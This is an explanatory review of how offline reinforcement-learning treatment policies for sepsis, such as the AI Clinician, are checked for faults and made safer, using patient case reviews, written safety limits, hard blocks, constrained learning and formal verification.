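1. Select cases that are likely to expose a fault. One rule picks states where doctors took the recommended action at most 1% of the time and the recommendation is more aggressive than usual care. Another picks starting states where the model predicts much better outcomes than the patients really had.
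2. Simulate roll-outs. A roll-out is a simulated patient course that the learned model predicts under a given policy. The program looks up the treatment for the current state, draws the next state at random using the probabilities in the transition table, and repeats until the simulated patient reaches survival or death, or 20 steps have passed. Because chance plays a part, each patient gets five roll-outs.
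3. Set the roll-outs beside the patient's real course and the clinical notes, and list whatever looks medically implausible.
4. Test each suspicion on the whole dataset.

The cases are deliberately selected to find bad recommendations, so their share among these cases does not indicate their share overall. The last step is meant to provide that overall figure.

### Two patients

The first rule found 15 states. In the one the team examined, vital signs and laboratory values were mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white cell count. Doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, probably just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Of the 632 times this state occurred in the training data, doctors made their most common choice 161 times and the policy's choice 6 times.

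One of the patients in this state had just had coronary bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, X-ray notes mentioned signs of fluid in the lungs. By 20 hours, when the roll-outs begin, her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both fluid and vasopressor. They later gave her drugs to remove fluid, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, with a real risk of filling her lungs with fluid.

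The roll-outs were also odd. Two of the five ended with the patient leaving intensive care within four hours of starting the vasopressor, and in most of the five she left while still on it. Doctors normally wean a patient off the drug and watch her before she leaves. Her simulated blood pressure hardly moved after the vasopressor began, although in her real record it had risen by the time step after a dose. In one roll-out she received a very high dose, 0.675 µg per kilogram per minute, and her pressure did not rise until about eight hours later, although vasopressors work within minutes.

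The policy recommended the unusual treatment because all six patients who received it survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the common one. But if the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Policy iteration uses the values of the next states rather than these survival rates directly, but it doesn't adjust for sample size either. As a safeguard, the AI Clinician dropped any treatment that occurred fewer than five times, and this one had occurred six times. A fixed minimum also lets through rarer choices in states with more visits. In a state with 632 visits, a treatment that occurred five times, or 0.8% of the time, would pass.

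The second rule selected a man who had collapsed and arrived with pneumonia and a large amount of fluid around one lung. Doctors drained more than a litre and found a tumour, later identified as stage IIIA lung cancer. They gave him a vasopressor to support his blood pressure and began to reduce it after 44 hours. Twelve days after the period that the team compared with the roll-outs, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. All five roll-outs predicted that he would be alive at 90 days. Two ended after four hours and another after twelve, although the average stay in intensive care is more than three days.

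Some of this mismatch could be due to chance, since the rule picks starting states whose patients did unusually badly. But chance doesn't explain the early endings, and no schedule of fluid and vasopressor would have cured the cancer. Ji and colleagues suspect that the states contain too little about underlying illness, such as his cancer or the first patient's operation. The reward may also have been wrong for him, because survival may no longer have been the goal while he was in intensive care. The AI Clinician's rule for excluding comfort-care patients could not have excluded him, because it removed only patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the data window and whose doctors had stopped a vasopressor.

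### From two patients to the whole dataset

The team then checked how common these oddities were, starting with recommendations that doctors rarely followed. Komorowski and colleagues had reported that more than 5% of doctors took the recommended action in 513 of 750 states, and cited this as evidence that the system avoids decisions doctors almost never make. Among the remaining third, the extreme cases are the few states, only 15, where Ji and colleagues found that 1% or less of doctors took the recommended action. These 15 come from a rebuilt policy, whose states may not match the original's one for one.

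Counting states understates the problem, however, because some states occur much more often than others. The 100 states with the rarest recommendations made up 13% of all states but 26.2% of the recorded steps. In those states, doctors had taken the recommended action 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state, compared with 35.7% for their most common choice. Doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87. In 49 of those 87 states, the recommended dose was in the upper half of the doses doctors give, so the heart-surgery patient's case was not unusual.

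The researchers next tested whether the policy or the model caused the early endings. They ran roll-outs under the clinicians' policy, which should resemble the real data. Too many of the simulated stays were very short, so the fault was in the model. They traced it to a shortcut in how the AI Clinician's developers prepared the data. Each record stops after 20 steps. If a patient was still in intensive care at that point, the code added an artificial final transition to survival or death, depending on the patient's outcome by day 90. The model therefore counts some patients as having left while doctors were still treating them. Because the transition table does not record the time step, these artificial endings can also occur at any earlier step of a simulated stay.

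A transition table that doesn't track elapsed time can mislead. Suppose every patient stays exactly ten steps in a single state. The table then gives a 10% chance of leaving at each step. Simulated stays still last ten steps on average, but 27% of them end within three. This is why the check that Komorowski and colleagues published could look so good, with an average simulated course of 14.51 steps against 14.42 in the data, even though the spread of lengths was wrong. The error also affects value estimates made inside such a model, because a discounted reward is worth more when it arrives sooner.

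The discharges on vasopressors turned out to be a pattern as well.

| Courses that ended in survival | On a vasopressor at the last step | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stays that ended in discharge (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Recorded stays cut off at step 20 (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Roll-outs under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Ji and colleagues think the 4-hour steps are part of the cause. The data include only the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so a patient who needed the drug briefly, recovered and went home three hours later appears to have still been on it at discharge. A few hundred such records are enough to make a vasopressor followed by discharge look like a route to survival, and the program optimised for that sequence.

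Reading two charts produced strong evidence that the rebuilt model has serious faults. The paper is weaker evidence about the method's reliability. One of its four authors is a physician, and the paper doesn't test whether other clinicians would flag the same things or how many faults they would miss.

### The dispute over one patient

The year before, Jeter and colleagues had based their argument on one patient with persistently low blood pressure. The patient's mean arterial pressure was below target for much of the period between about hours 20 and 35, yet their version of the policy recommended neither fluid nor vasopressor. They concluded that it had failed to learn the connection between low pressure and the need for treatment. Komorowski and colleagues dismissed the case as a "single cherry-picked trajectory" and asked about the clinical context.

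The example is weak evidence against the original AI Clinician, because it comes from a different model and Jeter and colleagues don't explain how they chose this patient. But the appeal to context is a weaker defence than it seems. The doctors may have had a good reason to tolerate such a low blood pressure. If that reason was missing from the data, the policy agreed with them by accident, and it would make the same recommendation for a patient with the same numbers but no such reason.

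A count of how often the policy recommended no treatment during hours with a MAP below 65, along with what happened to those patients, would have settled the matter, but neither side published one. Ji and colleagues did count cases of the opposite fault, in which the policy treated stable patients too aggressively. They used the original code, so the objection about a different model applies much less to them. Jeter and colleagues had also foreseen how this opposite fault might arise. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within a single four-hour step. The summary of that step may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, from which a program could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it.

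### When the advice departs from practice

Reviewers should not reject a recommendation just because doctors would not have chosen it. Jeter and colleagues came close to doing so when they argued that nearly two thirds of the patients had received no vasopressor and so did not need the system's advice. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this makes doctors the gold standard, and that a system like theirs may reveal new or infrequent treatment patterns. Their logic is right, because if every departure counts as an error, only a copy of current practice can pass. As Pei and colleagues note, imitation keeps a policy close to the evidence but ignores outcomes. Doctors also differ in the doses they choose, so a reviewer's surprise may only reflect the habits of one hospital.

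Still, the same reply defends the AI Clinician as safe because its decisions are fairly common and as useful because it may find uncommon ones. A policy can make both kinds of recommendation, but a single recommendation cannot be both. The more unusual the recommendation, the fewer patients there are to support it, and Zhao warns that policies may favour rare actions where there are the fewest data.

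So the reviewer needs grounds that don't depend on what doctors usually do. Komorowski and colleagues offer a medical argument for their policy's general tendency. They argue that large volumes of fluid can do harm, and that more patients should receive less fluid together with a low dose of vasopressor, mostly under 0.22 µg per kilogram per minute. They cite a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine improved control of shock. This argument may justify the policy's average recommendation, but a reviewer can also check individual recommendations against it. The advice for the heart-surgery patient fails this check because it included far more fluid than doctors gave, even though she had signs of fluid in her lungs. Many of the rarest recommendations also fail. In 49 of the 87 states where the rebuilt policy added a vasopressor, the dose was above the middle of the range, which is about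 0.22 in the original data.

The records may not show which dose is right. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models to predict how three scores of illness severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours, using hourly data from 33,779 patients. Models that received the doses doctors gave during those hours were about as accurate as models that did not. Shuffling the doses between patients or setting them all to zero changed the error by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Doctors' doses did vary, since a separate model could not predict them well, but the variation had little detectable relation to how patients did.

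Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might have made more use of the doses, and severity after a few hours is not the same as survival. If they are right, the data give little support to a policy's confident preference for an unusual dose, and a reviewer who thinks the dose is wrong can't prove it from the same data. The decision then has to be based on physiology, trials and the patient's notes.

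### Explanations that don't explain a decision

Developers often give reviewers a feature-importance plot, which ranks patient variables by how much they contribute to a model's predictions. For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues made these plots from two random forests. They trained one to predict from the patient variables whether the policy would recommend a drug, and the other to predict whether doctors had given it.

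Jeter and colleagues objected by imagining a policy that copies doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from anyone with many other illnesses. The plot would rank those illnesses near the top but would not show why any particular patient received a dose. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the plot is meant to flag those illnesses. They also rejected the claim that the plots for doctors and the policy should look the same. They were right, because the two forests predict different things.

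These rankings also don't show whether high or low values of a variable led the policy to treat, and they ignored the dose. A policy that gave vasopressors to patients with high blood pressure and withheld them from patients with low blood pressure would still have blood pressure at the top of its ranking, and the plot would look sensible.

Pei and colleagues point out that when a language model produces a justification together with its recommendation, a reader can mistake fluent text for evidence of benefit. In their system, a numerical model picks the dose by comparing estimated values, and a separate language model writes the rationale only after the dose is final. The text therefore can't influence the treatment, but it also isn't the reason for the dose. A reviewer can check the facts about the patient that the rationale lists, but should not count it as support for the recommendation.

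Clinicians can learn more by changing one input and seeing how the recommended dose changes. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, did this with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Guidelines treat a high level as a sign that a patient needs more resuscitation. They set lactate to each of 15 levels, kept the other inputs fixed, and averaged the recommended treatment over their test patients. One policy, trained to imitate doctors and given their earlier doses as input, recommended about 15% less treatment at moderate to high lactate than at the lowest level. The other, which they had designed to avoid this, recommended steadily more as lactate rose, ending about 10% higher. The imitating policy scored better on the usual measures, including estimated value (65.29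 against 63.43).

They attribute the lactate result to comfort care. Doctors often withdraw vasopressors from dying patients, whose lactate tends to be very high, and the database has no label for that decision. A program that copies this pattern will reduce treatment when a patient who could still recover gets worse. The explanation is plausible, but they could not confirm it without the label. The result also comes from a single training run of each policy, and it combines fluid and vasopressor in one measure, so it doesn't show which of them fell. A second test measured vasopressors alone. As blood pressure dropped, the imitating policy responded almost identically whether or not heart rate and lactate also rose, and on newer data from the same hospital it gave less vasopressor to the sicker version of the patient.

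Changing one value while holding the others fixed can also produce combinations that no real patient could have. Ren and Liao treat the test as a screen for faulty policies, and don't claim that passing it shows any benefit to patients. Used that way, the test is informative and takes little effort, and a clinician can run a version of it on any single case.

### A policy small enough to read

Clinicians can hardly review 750 states one by one. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a policy for treating low blood pressure that clinicians could read in full. The policy makes recommendations only where doctors disagree.

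For each hour of a patient's stay, the program looks for very similar patients, weighting the variables by how well they predict doctors' choices. A treatment counts as an option if at least 20 of these similar patients received it. If there is only one option, the policy makes no recommendation and usual care continues. If there are several, the hour is a decision point, and the program groups similar decision points into decision regions. It then learns which of four actions to recommend in each region: no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both. If patients often leave a region and return within three steps, the program splits it, because otherwise a policy could score well by keeping simulated patients moving between the same regions without ever reaching an outcome.

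The first version had 33 regions and defined low pressure as a systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) below 90 mm Hg. Clinicians reviewed the results and asked for changes. The revised version appears in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. It includes variables that clinicians considered important, such as whether blood carbon dioxide is in the normal range, and uses only hours with a MAP below 65 mm Hg. The revision reduced the training data from 555,196 steps to 102,844 and the number of regions to 19.

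The estimated advantage over current practice rose from 0.15 in an earlier iteration to 0.37, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the feedback helped. It may have, but the patients and variables also changed, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The effective sample size is more encouraging, at between 705 and 785 for the learned policies compared with about 1,000 for current practice. It stayed that high because a policy that chooses among common options keeps most of the patients in the calculation.

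The greater benefit is that clinicians could see where the policy differed from doctors' practice once it fitted on a page. In one region, blood pressure was only slightly low and the other values were unremarkable. Doctors tended to give a vasopressor, while two of the three versions of the policy, each trained with a different reward, recommended no treatment. The reviewers thought the policy might be reasonable and that doctors were perhaps reacting to blood pressure alone. In another region, the policy recommended both fluid and a vasopressor for patients who had already received a lot of each and needed high levels of oxygen. Doctors may have been holding back fluid there to protect the lungs, and the reviewers marked the region for investigation.

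In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two versions of the policy recommended no treatment at all. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same behaviour in 2018, but rarely used actions can't fully explain it here, because the method only allows actions that at least 20 similar patients received. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients did badly whatever doctors tried, so the program estimated little benefit from treating them. Some of the untreated patients may also have differed from the treated ones in ways the data don't show. Restricting a policy to common actions addresses sparse data but doesn't remove this confounding.

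The team also read the progress notes of 50 patients for whom the policy and the doctors disagreed, to learn the doctors' reasons. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for specific choices. Notes can reveal a diagnosis or an operation, as they did for the two patients above, but doctors seldom record why they chose one treatment at a given moment, so reviewers often have to guess.

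### A reviewer's checklist

A review needs some cases picked by rule, to find faults, and some picked at random, to show how common the faults are. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 100 random decisions, the true rate of bad ones could still be about 3%. At that rate, with 14 decisions per patient and independent errors, about a third of patients would receive at least one bad recommendation. When a case fails one of the checks below, the next step is to count how often the same fault occurs in the full dataset, since the cause is usually in the design and will affect other patients.

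| Check | What to ask | Case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | How many similar patients received this treatment, as a number and as a share? | Heart-surgery patient: 6 of 632 |
| Direction of dose | If the patient were sicker, would the dose move the right way? | Imitating policy: less treatment as lactate rose |
| Response of vital signs | Does the simulated blood pressure react to a vasopressor within one step? | Heart-surgery patient: little change, and in one roll-out a delay of about eight hours |
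| Continuity | Does the advice follow from the current treatment, and does the patient come off the drug before leaving? | Heart-surgery patient: restarted drugs that doctors had reduced or stopped, then discharge while still on a vasopressor |
| Implausible outcome | Could this treatment produce the predicted result, and that quickly? | Lung-cancer patient: alive at 90 days in all five roll-outs, two of which ended after four hours |
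| Missing context | What do the notes contain that the states leave out? | Lung-cancer patient: the tumour, and perhaps a change in the goal of care |
| Missing actions | Would a doctor choose something that is not on the policy's list? | Excess intubation when it was the only option; the lung-cancer patient's chest drain |

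## Tests against written safety limits

Some checks that clinicians make by hand can also be automated. Experts write a rule that describes a situation and a treatment that would be wrong in it, such as giving nothing to a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low. A program then checks every recommendation in a database against the rule and counts the violations. Here, a recommendation is unsafe if experts, using a stated criterion, have judged it likely to harm the patient.

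People can write a safety limit without knowing the best dose. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two researchers working on the AI Clinician, gives fluid as an example. Doctors disagree about the right amount, but they agree that more fluid harms a patient who already has far too much. The AI Clinician had no built-in rule against recommending more fluid for such a patient. The post compares this to a self-driving car with no rule against reversing into a wall.

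### From hazards to requirements

Safety engineers start from hazards, situations that could lead to harm if nobody controls them. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) looked for hazards in vasopressor treatment with a method that grew out of safety reviews of chemical plants. Their team of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers charted every step from sepsis screening to the nurse giving the drug. They then asked how the last step could go wrong, using a fixed list of prompts: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect.

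This produced six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change in dose, and a delay. A hazard list can only cover what experts agree is wrong, and researchers still disagree about whether earlier treatment is better, so the team left out "early".

Next they worked backwards through the chart to find causes. A sudden change of dose had 19 possible causes, including a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's calculation error and test results from the wrong patient. Only five were in the policy's design: its state variables, its reward, its training formula, its settings and its data. The team turned each of the five into a requirement for the developers. Even a perfect policy would leave the other causes in place, including a doctor's own first choice of dose.

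Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a full procedure of this kind, developed at the University of York, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. In its six stages, developers define what the learned component must do to keep the whole system safe, turn that into testable requirements, set standards for the data, train the model, verify it against the requirements, and test it where people will use it. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. At every stage they record their argument and evidence, which together form a safety case, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system is safe for a particular use. Under the guidance, developers also state explicitly how much risk is acceptable, for example compared with current practice.

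Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, such as labelled scans. Treatment records contain no such answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that a single action in a single state is hard to classify as safe or unsafe, so reviewers should examine sequences of steps. Their worked example is a simulated vehicle, but the argument applies well to vasopressors. A high dose may be reasonable for a patient already receiving nearly as much, but dangerous for one who was receiving none.

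### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Norepinephrine has a half-life of minutes or less, so patients react to a new dose quickly. A sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it too high or disturb the heart rhythm. Doctors therefore change the dose gradually, but a policy that considers only the patient's current state may change it abruptly.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured how often a learned policy made large changes in vasopressor dose. They rebuilt a published neural-network policy for sepsis and ran it on the records of 2,160 patients they had kept out of training. In 35% of these patients, the policy changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg per kilogram per minute between two consecutive doses. In this policy, a change that large means a jump between no vasopressor and the highest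 of five dose levels.

They then made two changes. They added the change from the previous dose to the state, so that the program had the information it needed to avoid jumps. They also added a penalty to the formula that training minimises:

$$\lambda \max(|\Delta| - 0.75,\; 0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero unless the change exceeds 0.75. The table combines results from both papers.

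| | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Share of time on a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Redesigned policy | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The redesign removed more than three quarters of the jumps. The new policy also recommended vasopressors about a third less often, which may explain part of the reduction but is too small a change to explain all of it, so the policy must also have become smoother.

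It is less clear whether the redesigned policy became smooth enough. The requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", with no numerical limit, which leaves developers free to decide afterwards that the result is close enough. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, although the policy still made sudden changes in almost three times as many patients as doctors did.

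The threshold also misses some large changes in dose. The typical doses at the five levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just under the limit, so neither the penalty nor the count would register it. Jia and colleagues' plots do show smaller changes overall, and a reviewer should ask for such plots as well as the count of changes above a threshold.

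The safer, redesigned policy had a lower estimated value than the original. Its estimated advantage over doctors was 0.91 points, compared with 3.74 for the original, a drop of about three quarters. These estimates are model-based and have all the weaknesses of that method, so the lost advantage may never have been real.

The test is also limited, like any test on past records, because the patients' blood pressure at each step reflects the doses that doctors gave earlier. The count of jumps in the policy's recommendations could have been different if the patients had received the policy's doses instead.

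### Four rules for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team included safety engineers from York and several of the system's developers. Over several rounds, expert clinicians defined four scenarios covering too little and too much of each drug. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The team then checked 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III.

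| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors gave the unsafe treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 (3%) | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg per kg per minute | 118,869 (12%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 (under 0.1%) | 356 (54%) |
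| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, and over 10 L more fluid in than out | Over 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37%) |

The pressures are in mm Hg, and each percentage in the last column is out of the times the condition occurred. One decision can break more than one rule, so adding up the last column would count some decisions twice. For example, giving nothing to a patient with a very low MAP and a low CVP breaks both A and C.

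The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not statistically significant. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds and found the same pattern. Their significance test treats every decision as independent, but successive decisions about one patient are closely related, so the test overstates how certain the differences are.

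They then retrained the policy with a new reward. It counted survival and death at 90 days as before, but now subtracted 30 points for each decision in the records that matched one of the four scenarios. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy.

| | Unsafe decisions, of 984,269 | Share | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
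| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than doctors. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which Festor and colleagues think was a response to the penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated.

The comparison with doctors is hard to interpret. In scenario A, doctors left dangerously low blood pressure nearly untreated more than half the time, but many of these decisions were probably not mistakes. They were more common in patients with less organ failure and low lactate, so doctors may have tolerated a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example to keep blood flowing to the brain after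 a haemorrhage. But Festor and colleagues also suggest that some sick patients stayed on high doses by mistake. The database doesn't separate justified decisions from mistakes, so a policy with fewer violations than doctors isn't necessarily safer.

The test of the retrained policy was easier than treating new patients would be. The team trained the policy to avoid these four scenarios, then counted violations of the same four in the training data. A fairer test would use patients kept out of training and include some hazards that the reward did not cover.

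The estimated values need even more caution. With rewards of +100 and −100, as in the 2018 version, and no discounting, a value of 99.5 would mean about 1 patient in 400 died. The doctors' value of 0 would mean half their patients died, but only about 22% died in the 2018 data, which the team selected in the same way. So both figures fail the ceiling check. Discounting can't explain this, because it would pull both values towards zero. Something must be wrong with the estimates or the scale.

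Festor and colleagues' estimates can't support their conclusion that a trade-off between performance and safety is "not really apparent here". As they acknowledge, the value of 90 includes penalties that the value of 99.5 does not, so comparing them doesn't show whether the retrained policy would save more or fewer patients.

### Why thousands of unsafe recommendations remain

Even after retraining, about 1 recommendation in 52 broke a rule that experts had written to describe obvious danger. A penalty lowers an unsafe treatment's score but doesn't rule it out. If survival and death are 200 points apart, a 30-point penalty cancels out a 15-percentage-point gain in survival. The program will still choose the unsafe treatment when the records seem to show a larger gain. With only six patients per treatment, a single extra survivor raises the survival rate by 17 percentage points, which is enough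 to outweigh the penalty.

The AI Clinician groups patients into states, which may weaken the penalty further. The policy gives the same recommendation to everyone in a state, but the rules apply to individual readings, and a state can include one patient with a MAP of 53 and another with 60. If the retrained version kept the original states, and only a fifth of the recorded uses of a treatment in one state broke a rule, the average penalty for that treatment in that state would be 6 points instead of 30.

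A hard block is a program that compares each recommendation with the patient's current readings just before it appears on the screen, and withholds it if it breaks a rule. For these four rules, the number of unsafe recommendations shown would fall from 18,929 to zero, provided the readings were present and correct. The block doesn't depend on doctors noticing unsafe recommendations, although they would stop some of them themselves.

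The developers then have to decide what to show instead. The policy's second choice may be nearly as bad, or be based on data from very few patients. Showing nothing is usually better, because the doctor then decides as they would without the system. It also makes a mistaken block fairly harmless, since a doctor who wants a high blood pressure for a patient with a brain haemorrhage can still order the blocked drug.

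However, blocking can hide a badly trained policy from reviewers. If the program often has to withhold advice, the policy has probably learned something wrong that affects the remaining advice too. The developers should report how often the program blocks advice and for which patients.

Constrained offline RL is a third approach, in which the safety limit is part of the learning problem. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, define the goal as

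$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \bar{c}$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected total reward under policy $\pi$, $V_c^\pi$ is the expected total safety cost, and $\bar{c}$ is the highest cost allowed. The cost might go up by one for every hour a patient spends with dangerously low blood pressure. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't require anyone to decide how many unsafe hours are worth one life. A second limit keeps the policy close to the combinations of patient state and treatment that occur in the records.

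The safety limit applies to the average across patients, so a limit of one unsafe hour per patient would allow 95 patients to have none and 5 to have 20 hours each. Yan and colleagues contrast their method with shielding, which checks each action as it happens. The program also learns its model of patients from the records, so real patients may exceed the limit if the model is wrong.

Yan and colleagues report that, on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, their policy had 78% lower estimated mortality and 51% more reward than doctors' decisions. If about 22% of patients died under usual care, about 5% would die under the policy. This effect is too large to be believable, as was the AI Clinician's original estimate.

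| Method | When it acts | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | During training | Lowers the score of unsafe treatments | The policy recommends one anyway if its estimated benefit is large enough |
| Limit on average cost | During training | Keeps the expected number of unsafe events below a chosen level in the learned model | A few patients have many unsafe events, or real patients respond differently from the model |
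| Hard block | Before the advice appears | Withholds any recommendation that breaks a written rule | The harm is one that no rule covers, or a reading is wrong |

Developers can combine these methods. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes ventilator policies that use a constrained set of settings and a reward for keeping the patient within a safe range. All three of its algorithms improved on doctors in the researchers' evaluation, but they balanced safety and performance differently.

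Developers should report violations separately from the reward, so that a good average reward doesn't hide them. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a safety measure that covers vasopressor doses above a set maximum, lactate above 4.0 mmol/L, and oxygen saturation below 88%. Only the vasopressor limit restricts treatment. The other two describe the patient's condition, and a very sick patient may cross them even with the best possible care.

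### Proofs about a learned model

Formal verification proves by calculation that a system has a stated property. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied it to ICU-Sepsis, a public model for testing RL programs. The model has 717 states and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Its transition probabilities come from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. COOL-MC, a software tool, follows a policy through such a model and calculates the exact probability of an event.

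The simplest property is that the patient eventually survives. Write $p(s)$ for the probability of survival from state $s$. It is 1 in the survival state, 0 in the death state, and everywhere else

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\; p(s')$$

where $T$ is the transition table and $\pi(s)$ is the treatment that the policy chooses. Solving these equations together gives the answer for every state. To find the best result that any policy could achieve, the program uses the treatment with the highest $p$ in each state. For the worst result, it uses the lowest.

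Gross illustrates the format with a toy model. In the first state, one treatment leads to survival 30% of the time and otherwise to a second state, from which 80% of patients survive. Survival with this treatment is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%. The other treatment leads to the second state 40% of the time and otherwise to death, so survival is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Simulating random patient courses would only approximate these exact survival rates.

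In the full model, the best possible policy has a survival probability of 87.5% and the worst 63.3%. No policy can bring the probability of reaching a state with low blood pressure (the lowest quarter of values) below 52.7%. Gross also trained a neural network policy and confirmed that it reached the maximum survival of 87.5%. Under that policy, about 54% of patients would at some point receive the highest fluid level without a vasopressor, and about 10% would receive the highest level of both.

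COOL-MC also showed that the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the policy's most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy had learned to adjust the last dose and made little use of the patient's condition, which might fail with patients unlike those in the model. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault, because with so few distinct states the network may simply have used the fluid volume to tell them apart.

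These results are proofs about the model, and they assume every transition probability is correct, including those that come from a few patients or from confounded comparisons. If a model discharges too many patients on a vasopressor, as Ji and colleagues found, a model checker will calculate the exact probability of this without any sign that it's unrealistic. The lower bound of 63.3% is also suspicious, because it means that in the model, a policy designed to kill as many patients as possible would save nearly two thirds of them. The records probably contain too few examples of terrible treatment for the model to represent its effects.

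Gross is clear that the benchmark should not guide medical practice, but the paper's term "shield" could mislead a reviewer. During training, the shield replaced any treatment that was not optimal in the model. It contains no clinical rule, so if the model wrongly favoured a dangerous treatment, the shield would enforce it.

Verification is more useful for safety when clinicians write the property to be checked. Gross suggests checking how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, which is close to Festor and colleagues' scenario A, but gives no figure for this. If the probability were above zero, clinicians could examine the particular states where the policy does this. If it were zero, the policy would never do this in the model, but a patient whose readings differ from their state's average could still receive the wrong advice.

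### Learning which treatments to avoid

Experts can only write rules for dangers they recognise. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to learn dangers from patient records. They define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do. Their program looks for treatments that lead to dead ends rather than for the best treatment. This is easier because the records may show that a treatment usually ends badly even if they can't show which alternative is best.

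The method trains one network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. A treatment's value is then the negative of the probability of death after it, assuming the best possible care from then on. A second network, with a reward of +1 for survival, checks the first one's warnings. If a treatment has at least an 80% probability of leading to a dead end or immediate death, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. A system that shows only one recommendation can't follow this rule literally, so its developers would have to choose a level of risk above which it never shows a treatment.

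From sepsis records, Fatemi and colleagues concluded that 12% of treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Confounding makes this figure doubtful, because clinicians may have given some of these treatments in response to a patient getting worse. A warning from such a program is a good reason for a clinician to look at the case, but it needs more supporting evidence than a rule based on known physiology does before it blocks anything.

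### Why rules can't replace the policy

The experts' rules exclude only extremes, so they can't replace a learned treatment policy. For a patient with a MAP below 55, scenario A excludes giving no vasopressor together with little or no fluid. That removes two or three of the AI Clinician's 25 actions. The rest range from a small dose of vasopressor alone to the highest level of both drugs. None of the four rules applies to a patient whose MAP is between 55 and 75, a range that includes the usual target of 65 and most of the values that doctors argue about. Trials haven't shown the right dose in that range, so experts can't write a rule for it.

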